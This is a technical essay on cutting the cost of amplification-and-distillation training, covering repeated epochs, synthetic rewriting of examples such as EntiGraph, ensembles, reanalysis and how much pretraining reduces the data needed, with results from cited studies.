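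A widely used model has to answer relatively few questions before distillation saves more calls than it used. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argued that developers can be extremely wasteful in training because they spread the cost "across billions of sessions". A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never do enough work to justify the training. One person can work on only one project at a time, while a model can work on a great many. Spread over a billion questions, 210 million call-equivalents come to about a fifth of a call per question. Even a hundred times as many examples would add only 21 calls per question, while distillation saves 15,625.

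Patel was writing about common office tasks. The argument is weaker for rare ones, where the computing cost is hardest to justify. A city that wants to compare two transit designs once would do better to run the whole tree, at 15,625 calls, than to train for six rounds. The argument also covers only the total cost, so a developer still needs the people and the computers before the first user arrives, and a rival with a cheaper training method would keep an advantage.

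## Training many times on the same amplified examples

The simplest way to use fewer amplified examples is to train on each one more often, which raises R and lowers N in the cost formula. In pretraining, repetition can make a dataset as useful as one about three to five times its size. For models learning to write out long reasoning, training repeatedly on an eighth of the examples can work nearly as well as using the full set. Repetition seems to save less when the skill is new to the network. Stored answers also go out of date as the amplified system improves.

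### Four hundred examples, 128 times each

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, started with three models that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned these models, or trained them further, on long chains of thought that other models had written for questions in maths, coding and other subjects. The datasets doubled in size from 200 examples up to 51,200, and training lasted between 1 and 256 epochs. Each update used one example, so the number of updates was N × R, and no run had more than 51,200.

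A run with the maximum number of updates could train on 51,200 examples once, 400 examples 128 times, or anything in between. The model Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. The tests were the AIME maths competitions of 2024 and 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B, average score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly |
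|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B stopped improving at about 16 epochs, when it had almost completely memorized its training examples. In the flat part of the column, 400 examples did as well as 3,200, which saves money for someone paying for data. But Qwen3-4B scored highest after 8 epochs and had lost more than half of that score by 128. It memorized faster than the other two models, and its higher learning rate meant that each update changed its weights more. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping when a model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly.

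More distinct examples still help. In another experiment, Olmo3-7B trained on maths solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. After 16 epochs, it averaged 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600. The larger run also had four times as many updates, which could explain some of the gain but not all of it, because training on 800 examples for 32 epochs took the same number of updates as the larger run and scored only 30.1%.

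When a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the solutions, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised the score only from 20.6% to 20.8%. In iterated amplification, the team is weakest in the early rounds, so those rounds may be a bad time to generate a large dataset.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar benefit with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which scored 14.7% on AIME 2024 before training. All three of their runs had 640 updates:

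| Distinct examples | Epochs | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| about 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| about 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The last two runs are the most useful for estimating the cost of a round because both use every example eight times. Cutting the data to an eighth also cut the training compute to an eighth, and kept about 92% of the improvement on AIME. Ren and colleagues saw clear signs of overfitting only when they trained for 16 epochs at double the learning rate, held constant.

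### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain in the first study came from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Olmo3-7B could write up to 30,000 tokens per question, and after one epoch on 51,200 examples it often reached that limit before giving an answer. Across the tests, models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% for models trained for 32 epochs.

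Kopiczko and colleagues looked at this more closely using 792 GPQA answers from each model. The single-epoch model finished 244 answers and got 43.0% of those right. The model trained on 3,200 examples for 16 epochs finished 781 and got 40.6% right. Repetition tripled the number of correct answers, from 105 to 317, while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. Repetition may still have improved the reasoning, since the single-epoch model probably finished the easier questions more often.

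Solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as correct ones. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on wrong solutions and 37.3% when trained on correct ones. One possible reason is that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. Kopiczko and colleagues also suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

Both results make the study less relevant to distillation than its headline figure suggests. A student that gives its verdict on a transit plan in one sentence won't run out of room, so learning to finish its answers can't help it. It also has to learn what the team concluded, and if it were trained on wrong verdicts, it would presumably give wrong verdicts.

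### When the skill is new

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested repetition on a skill the model didn't have, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 0.2% of these problems within the limit, although it could often solve them with four times as many tokens. After training on many different worked solutions once each, it solved 66.3% of new problems. After the same amount of training on a small set of solutions, repeated several times, it solved 37.9%. A third version, trained on the same few problems but with a different solution each time, scored between the two.

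The student learned a good deal from repetition, but much less than from new examples. This is only one artificial task, and the student was learning to write a short procedure, not to answer directly. The task is still closer to distillation than competition maths is, because the student starts out unable to do what the examples demonstrate.

For shorter tasks, the best number of epochs may be small. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that loss on new examples was lowest at about two epochs and then rose. Scores on the trained task held up, but other abilities declined. One model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues, by contrast, found that many epochs on 200 examples did less damage to general knowledge than one epoch on a larger dataset with the same number of updates. The two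 studies used different training tasks and measured different abilities, so a developer would have to check both instruction following and general knowledge.

### Repetition in pretraining

Researchers have studied repetition most systematically in pretraining, where the worry is running out of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that up to four epochs were almost as good as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They fitted a formula for how much new data R epochs are worth, as a multiple of the original dataset:

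worth = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

By the formula, training for four epochs is worth about as much as training for one epoch on 3.7 times as much new data. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5 times as much data, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times as much. The formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more epochs, though some of the models in the study did.

Newer measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on new data, using models of up to 361 million parameters in their main experiment. Tokens were worth nearly as much in the second epoch as new ones. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs for short training runs, and after about ten for the longest. At that point the whole dataset is worth

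1 + ½ × (R − 1)

times its original size, or about 3 times for R = 5 and 5.5 times for R = 10. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, the model ended up worse than if it had read the same data only once.

On a fixed dataset, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. But in the fine-tuning study, the smallest model's performance was the first to decline, so it isn't clear how many passes a frontier model could make over a small set of amplified examples. Going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it worked much better than repeating one part several times and then moving on.

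### Weight decay and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They mostly used 200 million tokens, about the number of words a person hears and reads by adulthood. With the usual training method, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse.

Their first change was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. A weight then stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero, so the network has more trouble memorizing the quirks of individual texts. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With that setting, larger models consistently did better than smaller ones.

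The second change was to train several networks on the same data and average their predictions, which makes them an ensemble. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the texts in a different order. According to one theory, a single network learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and networks with different starting weights learn different ones. Large ensembles did best when each member was trained with about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as a network used alone. These settings make each member overfit more, but averaging cancels out many of their mistakes.

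| Method | Best loss with unlimited size | Data the usual method would need to match it | Same figure for the best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, with the best number of epochs | 3.75 | 1 times | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Weight decay, larger networks and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The factor of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large networks. The measured factor of 3.75 comes from five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each. These gains are in addition to any gain from repeating the data, because the usual method in the first row already repeats it.

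An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computing per answer as a single network, but distillation can remove most of the extra computing. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks, then trained a single network of the same size from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original. The best single network had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the distilled student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. Even text from one 300-million-parameter network could improve a new network of the same size.

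In a round of amplification, a developer could similarly train eight students on the same amplified examples, have them answer more questions together, and train a final student on both the examples and the answers. This would take more than eight times the training compute but no further calls to the amplified system, which is probably worthwhile if each example costs $100.

It is less certain how well this works on a model that has already been pretrained. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, further on 4 billion tokens of maths text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, slightly better than the 39.2% of a single model trained on 73 billion tokens at standard settings. They call this a 17.5-fold saving. But some of it came from using fewer examples per update, which raised the score by 3.9 points and wasn't done in the 73-billion-token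 run. Repeating the data added only 1.3 points and the ensemble another 4.8, while stronger weight decay didn't help.

### What happens in the next stage of training

Training on the same text many times can do damage that shows up only later. Sheikh trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions to competition problems, with the same number of updates. One copy was trained on 4,480 solutions once each, and the other on 579 solutions about eight times each. Both solved about 95% of new problems. After one further epoch of training on everyday instructions, the first copy still solved 94.8%, but the second solved 86.0%. In two harsher tests, the second copy dropped to 59.3% and 22.5%.

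Seeing a different correct solution to the same problem each time prevented the damage. Making the original solutions 6.25% of the new training data also prevented it in one of the milder stages. Five updates of reasoning training, with 160 examples in total, restored almost all the lost accuracy, so the model hadn't really forgotten how to reason. Sheikh trained only small add-ons to the models' weights, and the damage could be larger or smaller when all the weights change.

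*Solvent* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that plans how to make chemical compounds. A version trained for three epochs on a set of worked examples did better at the start of later reinforcement learning than a version trained for one epoch. By the end, the one-epoch version was ahead, 53.4% to 47.4%.

If the next round of iterated amplification starts from the previous student, it is a later stage of training. Its examples may offer some protection because they require the same kind of reasoning as the old ones. The developer could also start every round from the original model, as Guan and colleagues did in *rStar-Math*. The safest remedy is to train on new solutions to old questions, but this takes a lot of work here because the amplified system has to produce each solution.

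### Old answers and newer networks

Within a round, the amplified system stays the same while the student trains, so its answers are as good on the sixteenth pass as on the first. In the next round, the amplified system can call a better student, so its old answers may no longer be the best it can give. If the developer keeps training on them, the student learns to imitate the earlier, weaker system. In the 2018 experiments, dropping each question-answer pair after about ten uses limited this problem.

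Some answers stay the same when the team improves. If the first team correctly worked out that a derivative is 9, a better team will get 9 too. But when assessing a transit plan, a better team might notice a risk that the first one missed. Having the better team redo a random 1% of the old questions would give a rough idea of how many answers have changed, with about 1% of the work of redoing them all.

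MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, trains a network to imitate a search, as Expert Iteration does, but its search relies on the program's own predictions of how the game will develop. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which searches positions from earlier games again with the latest network. This gives the network a new and usually better target to imitate for each position. The variant used these new targets in 80% of its updates and trained on each position about 20 times as often as ordinary MuZero.

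With 200 million frames of play per Atari game, Reanalyze had a median score of 731%, where 100% is the level of a human tester. Ordinary MuZero scored 2,041% but used 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, later tested an improved version with different amounts of play:

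| Frames of play per game | Median score |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,332% |
| 200 million | 1,006% |
| 20 million | 127% |

Cutting play tenfold lowered the score by only about a quarter, but a second tenfold cut removed most of what was left. All three versions did the same number of searches and updates, so reanalysis reduced the amount of play but not the amount of searching.

In amplification, a question takes the place of the game position, and the team's work takes the place of the search. Answering a question often takes much more work than producing one, so reusing old questions but recomputing their answers saves only the smaller part of the work. If each answer takes ten calls, recomputing the answers to a million old questions takes ten million calls, the same as answering a million new ones. *rStar-Math* recomputed in this way, searching the same problems again in every round.

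Recomputing can still save a lot when questions take a lot of work to prepare, for example if each needs a survey of how many people use a bus route. It might also save some human time. A person's old subquestions may still be good, so the new student could answer them again. The person would then only have to combine the new subanswers, and if a human predictor can do that, the person may not be needed again.

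### How much reuse can save

For an ordinary round, reuse could plausibly reduce the number of distinct examples by a factor of three to eight. The lower figure comes from short pretraining runs and the higher one from long-reasoning experiments, where that much reuse lowered accuracy by a few points. If a single-pass round needs 50,000 examples at $100 each, reuse would cut the cost of the data from $5 million to between $625,000 and $1.7 million. Strong weight decay and ensembles might reduce it further.

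The factor doesn't apply to counts of examples that were already reused. For instance, Deng and colleagues' network went through the same 808,000 multiplication problems about 31 times.

Repetition also can't supply information that the examples leave out. The network that Bai and colleagues trained only on answers still couldn't multiply four-digit numbers after 60 epochs. In the long-reasoning studies, the models are trained on every step and write out the steps when they answer. None of these studies tests how far reuse can go when a student has to learn the team's conclusions and give them without the steps, or what happens when this continues over several rounds.

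## Writing new training text from a few amplified examples

A developer can have a language model write new texts from an amplified example instead of training on the same example many times. This synthetic augmentation works well for teaching a network facts. In one experiment, training a model on 455 million tokens written from 1.3 million tokens of books and articles improved its accuracy 80% as much as letting it look up the originals. Augmentation can also teach a network conclusions that follow from the examples, but not how the amplified system would judge a genuinely new question.

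### Why one version of a fact isn't enough

A network can memorize a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, including details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

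| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the network did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A network more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

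Allen-Zhu and Li then trained simple classifiers to read facts out of the network's internal state. With only one biography per person, a classifier couldn't identify the employer from the state just after the name, only from the state just before the network output the employer. The network had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts from the name alone. People show a milder version of this effect. In the skydiving experiments, varied examples seemed to prepare them better for new problems than repeated ones did.

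Even with one biography per person, the network answered 86.6% of questions correctly when its training included the questions about half the people from the start. Amplified examples are already questions and answers, so they may need less rewriting than plain text. Varying only some people's biographies improved the network's answers about the others too.

The direction in which a training sentence states a fact also matters. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences such as one saying that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When the test gave the description and asked for the name, accuracy was near zero. The model got nearly every question right when it had the sentences in its context. The researchers therefore had a model write such reversals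 and other inferences in context, and added them to the training data. Accuracy after training was then about as high as with the sentences in context.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, developed a method called EntiGraph for teaching a model the contents of a small collection of documents. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts. For a linear algebra textbook, these might include "vector" and "linear space".
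2. The model reads the document again and writes about how two or three of these entities are related in it. It repeats this for many pairs and triples.
3. The student trains on the resulting texts by predicting the next token, with some general text mixed in to limit forgetting.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the writing model has plenty of topics. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write new text about 265 articles and short books. The student, Llama 3 8B, then answered 4,609 questions with four options each.

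| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Trained on the original documents | below 39.5% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph texts | 56.2% |
| No further training, but able to look up passages | 60.4% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph texts and able to look up passages | 62.6% |

EntiGraph added 16.7 points, 80% of the 20.9 points added by looking up passages. Looking up passages isn't a very high standard, since GPT-4 scored 86% when given the whole document. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, so each further point took more text than the last.

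Plain rephrasing levelled off much sooner. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase the documents repeatedly with three different prompts, and stopped at 38 million tokens because further paraphrases added little. They blame a lack of variety. This seems more likely to come from how the facts are grouped than from the wording, since a paraphrase keeps each fact next to the same facts, while EntiGraph brings together facts from different parts of a document. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang's doctoral thesis (2026), reports that only about 0.5% of eight-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the source document, compared with 0.2% for EntiGraph.

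### Cheaper writers and shorter documents

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the texts, but the student probably wasn't just learning GPT-4's general knowledge, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, less than the student. Yang also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the student, writing the texts. Accuracy was lower for any given amount of text but rose at the same rate as text was added. On a harder set of 15 technical lecture transcripts, EntiGraph raised accuracy less, from 48.3% to 53.9%.

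A simpler method does at least as well. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts to produce texts such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. On the same books and articles, this reached 57.0% with a writing model that costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

They also ran tests on 200 short Wikipedia passages, with Qwen2.5-7B as both writer and student. Each method in the table except the first and last produced about 120 million tokens, roughly 4,000 times the combined length of the passages.

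| Training text | Accuracy without the passages |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Texts from a writer trained to improve the student's test score | 74.2% |
| Plain paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Texts from the seven prompts | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passages in context | 91.4% (with passages) |

Plain rephrasing can work well when documents are short, perhaps because they contain few distant facts to connect. The specially trained writer did better when there was little synthetic text, but its texts became so similar that adding more hardly helped. *KItCAT* (2026) adds variety with even less compute by corrupting random tokens in the student's input. This can partly replace paraphrases, though using both works best.

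### What a set of documents implies

Yang and colleagues explain EntiGraph's success with a simple model in which each document states links between pairs of entities, and the student memorizes the links it is trained on. If the documents link A to B and B to C, the student memorizes those two links but doesn't learn the one from A to C. EntiGraph follows the chain and writes out the missing link, but it can't link two entities that no chain connects.

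In a large random network of links, the share of pairs that EntiGraph can eventually connect is

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

Here λ is the average number of links leading out of each entity, and ρ, the smallest solution of the second equation, is the chance that the chains leading out of an entity soon die out. The expression is squared because the first entity has to lead to many others and many others have to lead to the second.

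With two links per entity, ρ is about 0.20 and the ceiling C is about 63%. With three links, C is about 88%. More synthetic text brings the student closer to the ceiling, while a new amplified example can raise the ceiling by adding links. This distinction also applies to real documents, although they aren't random networks.

### Examples from one transcript

Suppose the amplified system compares a tram line costing $900 million with bus lanes costing $400 million. Its subanswers are that the tram would carry 60,000 passengers a day and the bus lanes 45,000, that the bus lanes cost $500 million less, and that the tram could go 30% over budget while a later council might remove the bus lanes. The person decides that the city can't afford the overrun and chooses the bus lanes. A language model could write many new examples from this transcript:

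| New example | Does it need a fresh run? |
|---|---|
| Each subquestion with its answer | No, the transcript contains the answer |
| The main question reworded, or asking which design to reject | No |
| The cost per daily passenger ($15,000 for the tram, about $8,900 for the bus lanes) | No, this is arithmetic |
| Why the risk of an overrun decided the matter | No, the person gave the reason |
| The same question with different street names | No, unless the location affects an answer |
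| The same question with a $1 billion tram | Probably not, since the rejected design only gets worse |
| The same question with a $500 million tram | Yes, the tram now costs less per passenger |
| The same question for a city with a large reserve fund | Yes, the person's reason may no longer apply |
| The same question with a ferry as a third option | Yes |

Changing an example's details is the riskiest way to write new text from it, because a language model can easily change the tram's price and copy the old verdict. It is safer in mathematics. If someone changes the beginner's calculus problem from x = 1 to x = 2, the answer changes from 9 to 38, and ordinary software can calculate the new answer.

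The student may also learn less from the subanswers than expected, given how many there are. The current network produced them, so if training continues from that network, the student can probably give most of them already. They are more useful if each round retrains the student from an earlier model.

If the three subanswers and the verdict are each written in ten versions, one transcript provides 40 examples. At $100 per fresh run, a developer could then get 50,000 examples from 1,250 transcripts for $125,000 instead of $5 million. But these examples cover only 1,250 main questions. The saving holds if the student needed 50,000 examples to get each fact in enough forms, but most of it disappears if the student needed them to cover enough different cities.

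### Does rewriting add any information?

The central objection to augmentation is that rewriting a transcript adds no information about what the amplified system would say on a new question. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, base a general version of this on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the student should learn, D the data and Z the trained student. If training uses no other source of information about X, then

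I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. Here, X would be the amplified system's answers to new questions and D the transcripts. Rewriting D before training can't raise the limit. An outside signal S, such as a proof checker or a fixed teacher, can:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information S provides about X beyond what D already provides. A language model that rewrites transcripts is partly an outside signal, because it adds general knowledge about trams and budgets. It presumably contains very little information about how much risk this particular person would accept.

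Finzi, Qiu and colleagues reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that such theorems assume a learner with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a short algorithm. In principle these determine everything it learned, but working out its strategies from them takes an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, in the 2018 amplification experiments, a short program and the puzzles determined every correct answer, but the students still needed millions of amplified answers to learn from.

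Computation doesn't always produce something learnable. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, using three rules that are about equally simple. Under the first rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once and then had nothing more to learn. Under the second, the results looked random and the models made no progress. Under the third, the models kept improving as training went on. Finzi and colleagues advise choosing transformations that are hard to reverse. A paraphrase is usually easy to turn back into the original, while a conclusion drawn from several facts is not. This may be another reason EntiGraph did better than rephrasing.

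Yang's thesis provides evidence that the reply holds for ordinary text. Yang trained a model on pairs of related documents to write one from the other, then used it to expand the original collection without help from a stronger model. The new text gave a 3-billion-parameter network about 43% of the improvement from having 20 times as much original text, and a 6-billion-parameter network about 58%.

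The reply answers the objection for anything the transcripts determine, such as the tram's cost per passenger. It doesn't answer it for the city with a reserve fund, because two people could agree with every line of the transcript and still choose differently for that city.

### Copied errors and the cost of checking

Rewriting also copies the amplified system's mistakes. If the figure of 45,000 bus passengers is wrong, all ten versions of that answer repeat it, and the cost per passenger is wrong too. Mistakes made during rewriting are less serious if they differ between versions. According to Li and colleagues, random errors tend to cancel out in training, while consistent ones build up.

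They also saw errors build up in a model that judged other models' answers. Each new version trained on the previous version's judgements, with no outside standard. The judge became stricter each time, until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers stayed the same. A developer who uses a model to check rewritten examples should therefore keep that model fixed or regularly test it against human judgements.

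Yang reports that the researchers checked 150 EntiGraph sentences themselves. About 53% were subjective, and the source document supported 94% of the rest. Yang expects more false statements when the source is harder, such as a research paper. Subjective sentences are more of a problem for amplified data, because a verdict on a transit plan is partly subjective and a checker can't simply look it up.

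Checking the new examples can easily cost more than generating the transcripts. If an expert earns $100 an hour and spends five minutes on each of the 50,000 examples, the checks cost about $417,000, over three times as much as the 1,250 transcripts. It makes more sense to check the transcripts carefully before rewriting them, since their mistakes spread to the new examples, and then have the expert check 5% of those examples for about $21,000. Software or a fixed model can compare the rest with their transcripts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) builds a similar comparison into the writer's training, rewarding the writer for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the student has yet to learn.

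### When augmentation can replace new examples

Augmentation is a good substitute for new amplified examples when the student has to learn facts the team has already established, or conclusions that follow from them. For example, if a round mostly teaches the contents of a hundred transit reports, a few careful transcripts per report and many rewrites may be enough.

For teaching methods, writing new text from a few amplified examples is probably a partial substitute for producing more amplified examples. In a preliminary test by Lampinen and colleagues, which used an invented procedure similar to taking derivatives, augmentation helped models apply combinations of rules that were missing from the training data. But in the base-7 multiplication experiment, new solutions to old problems couldn't fully replace new problems. If software can calculate the answers to new problems, a developer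 can have both varied solutions and new problems without running the amplified system again.

Augmentation is a poor substitute for more amplified examples when the student has to learn the person's judgement. Even for facts, Lampinen and colleagues found that models still struggled with categories when the training data gave only one fact about them. A student learning how much financial risk a city should accept needs verdicts on cities with different finances. A language model can help by proposing changes that might reverse a verdict, such as the $500 million tram, and the developer can then do fresh runs on those cases.

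## How much a pretrained network already knows before distillation

Pretraining reduces the number of amplified examples a student network needs. When networks were trained to predict computer code, pretraining on English helped as much as adding hundreds of times the code they were trained on. For a language model learning to reason at length, 1,000 examples produced about 40% of the improvement that 500,000 did. The reduction is less certain when the student has to do something new, and nobody seems to have measured whether later rounds of distillation need more examples than early ones.

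### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured pretraining in units of data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first trained on English text. The researchers then worked out how much extra Python a network starting from random weights would need to match a pretrained network of the same size. They call this amount the effective data transferred. When Python is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

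D_T = k × D_F^α × M^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python the pretrained network trains on (both in characters), and M is the number of parameters. For networks pretrained on English, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. A network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python gets

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

This is about 475 times the Python it trained on. From the networks' measured performance, Hernandez and colleagues give a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here. If an amplified example were 600 characters long, the pretrained network would have trained on 500 examples, and a network without pretraining would need nearly 240,000 to match it.

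| Parameters | Characters of Python | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 341 million | about 1,140 |

Using ten times as much Python makes the transferred data only 1.5 times larger, while using ten times as many parameters makes it 2.4 times larger. A developer whose examples are very expensive might therefore gain more from a larger student than from more data, though a larger student takes more computing to train and run.

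The choice of pretraining text also matters. If half of it is code in other programming languages, the formula (with new constants) gives 545 million characters for the first row, nearly four times as much. A student pretrained on a lot of text about transport planning would presumably need fewer transit examples.

All these figures are for predicting text in one programming language. They show that pretraining can replace a lot of task data, but the factor of 475 could be far too high or too low for questions that need judgement.

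### When a thousand examples are enough

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues found in the LIMA study that 1,000 examples could train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Two 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, extended the idea to long mathematical reasoning, each using about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

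In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) compared these small sets with much larger ones by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote the solutions in s1, LIMO and their own collection, also called NaturalThoughts.

| Training set | Examples | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.0% | 49.1% |
| LIMO | 817 | 34.0% | 56.5% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 36.9% | 59.4% |
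| NaturalThoughts, chosen at random | 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% |
| NaturalThoughts, chosen at random | 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% |
| NaturalThoughts, chosen at random | 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| NaturalThoughts, chosen at random | 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 10,000 | 33.9% | 72.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 37.8% | 82.2% |

A thousand random examples did about as well as the hand-picked ones, so careful selection doesn't explain why small sets work. But scores kept rising up to 500,000 examples. Part of the rise may come from longer training, since the smallest random set was used for 10 epochs, or 10,000 presentations, and the largest for 8 epochs, or 4 million presentations. Extra passes might have helped the small set, though repetition alone probably couldn't have closed the gap.

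On MATH, 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, another open reasoning dataset, did as well as 500,000 from NaturalThoughts. Li and colleagues think most of their NaturalThoughts questions don't resemble those in maths tests. On the science questions in GPQA, the same OpenThoughts3 examples did worse than 1,000 from NaturalThoughts. Choosing questions close to those the next team will need answered probably helps a round of distillation a lot.

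More data can also help one ability and hurt another. When Qwen-2.5-7B trained on 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples instead of 100,000, its MATH score rose from 88.1% to 91.2%, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 62.8% to 59.1%.

Selecting harder examples helped somewhat. Li and colleagues kept questions on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with a model that doesn't reason at length. With 100,000 of these, the student scored 45.2% on GPQA, compared with 42.5% for a random set. This saves less amplification than it seems to, because a developer can't tell whether the team disagrees with the student until the team has answered. Discarding the easy examples afterwards saves training time, but the developer has already spent c on each.

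### Eliciting and teaching

Eliciting brings out an ability the network already has, while teaching gives it one it lacks. A network that can differentiate but answers every calculus problem with an essay needs only a few examples of short answers. If it doesn't know the product rule, it needs examples from which it can learn the rule, and short answers alone may not be enough.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how much a pretrained network already knows about a task. They define a task's complexity, for a given network, as the length of the shortest program that uses the network to reach a chosen score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a very short program works, the network must already have most of what the task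 requires. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. The true lengths may be lower than the ones they found.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 545 bytes raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little more.

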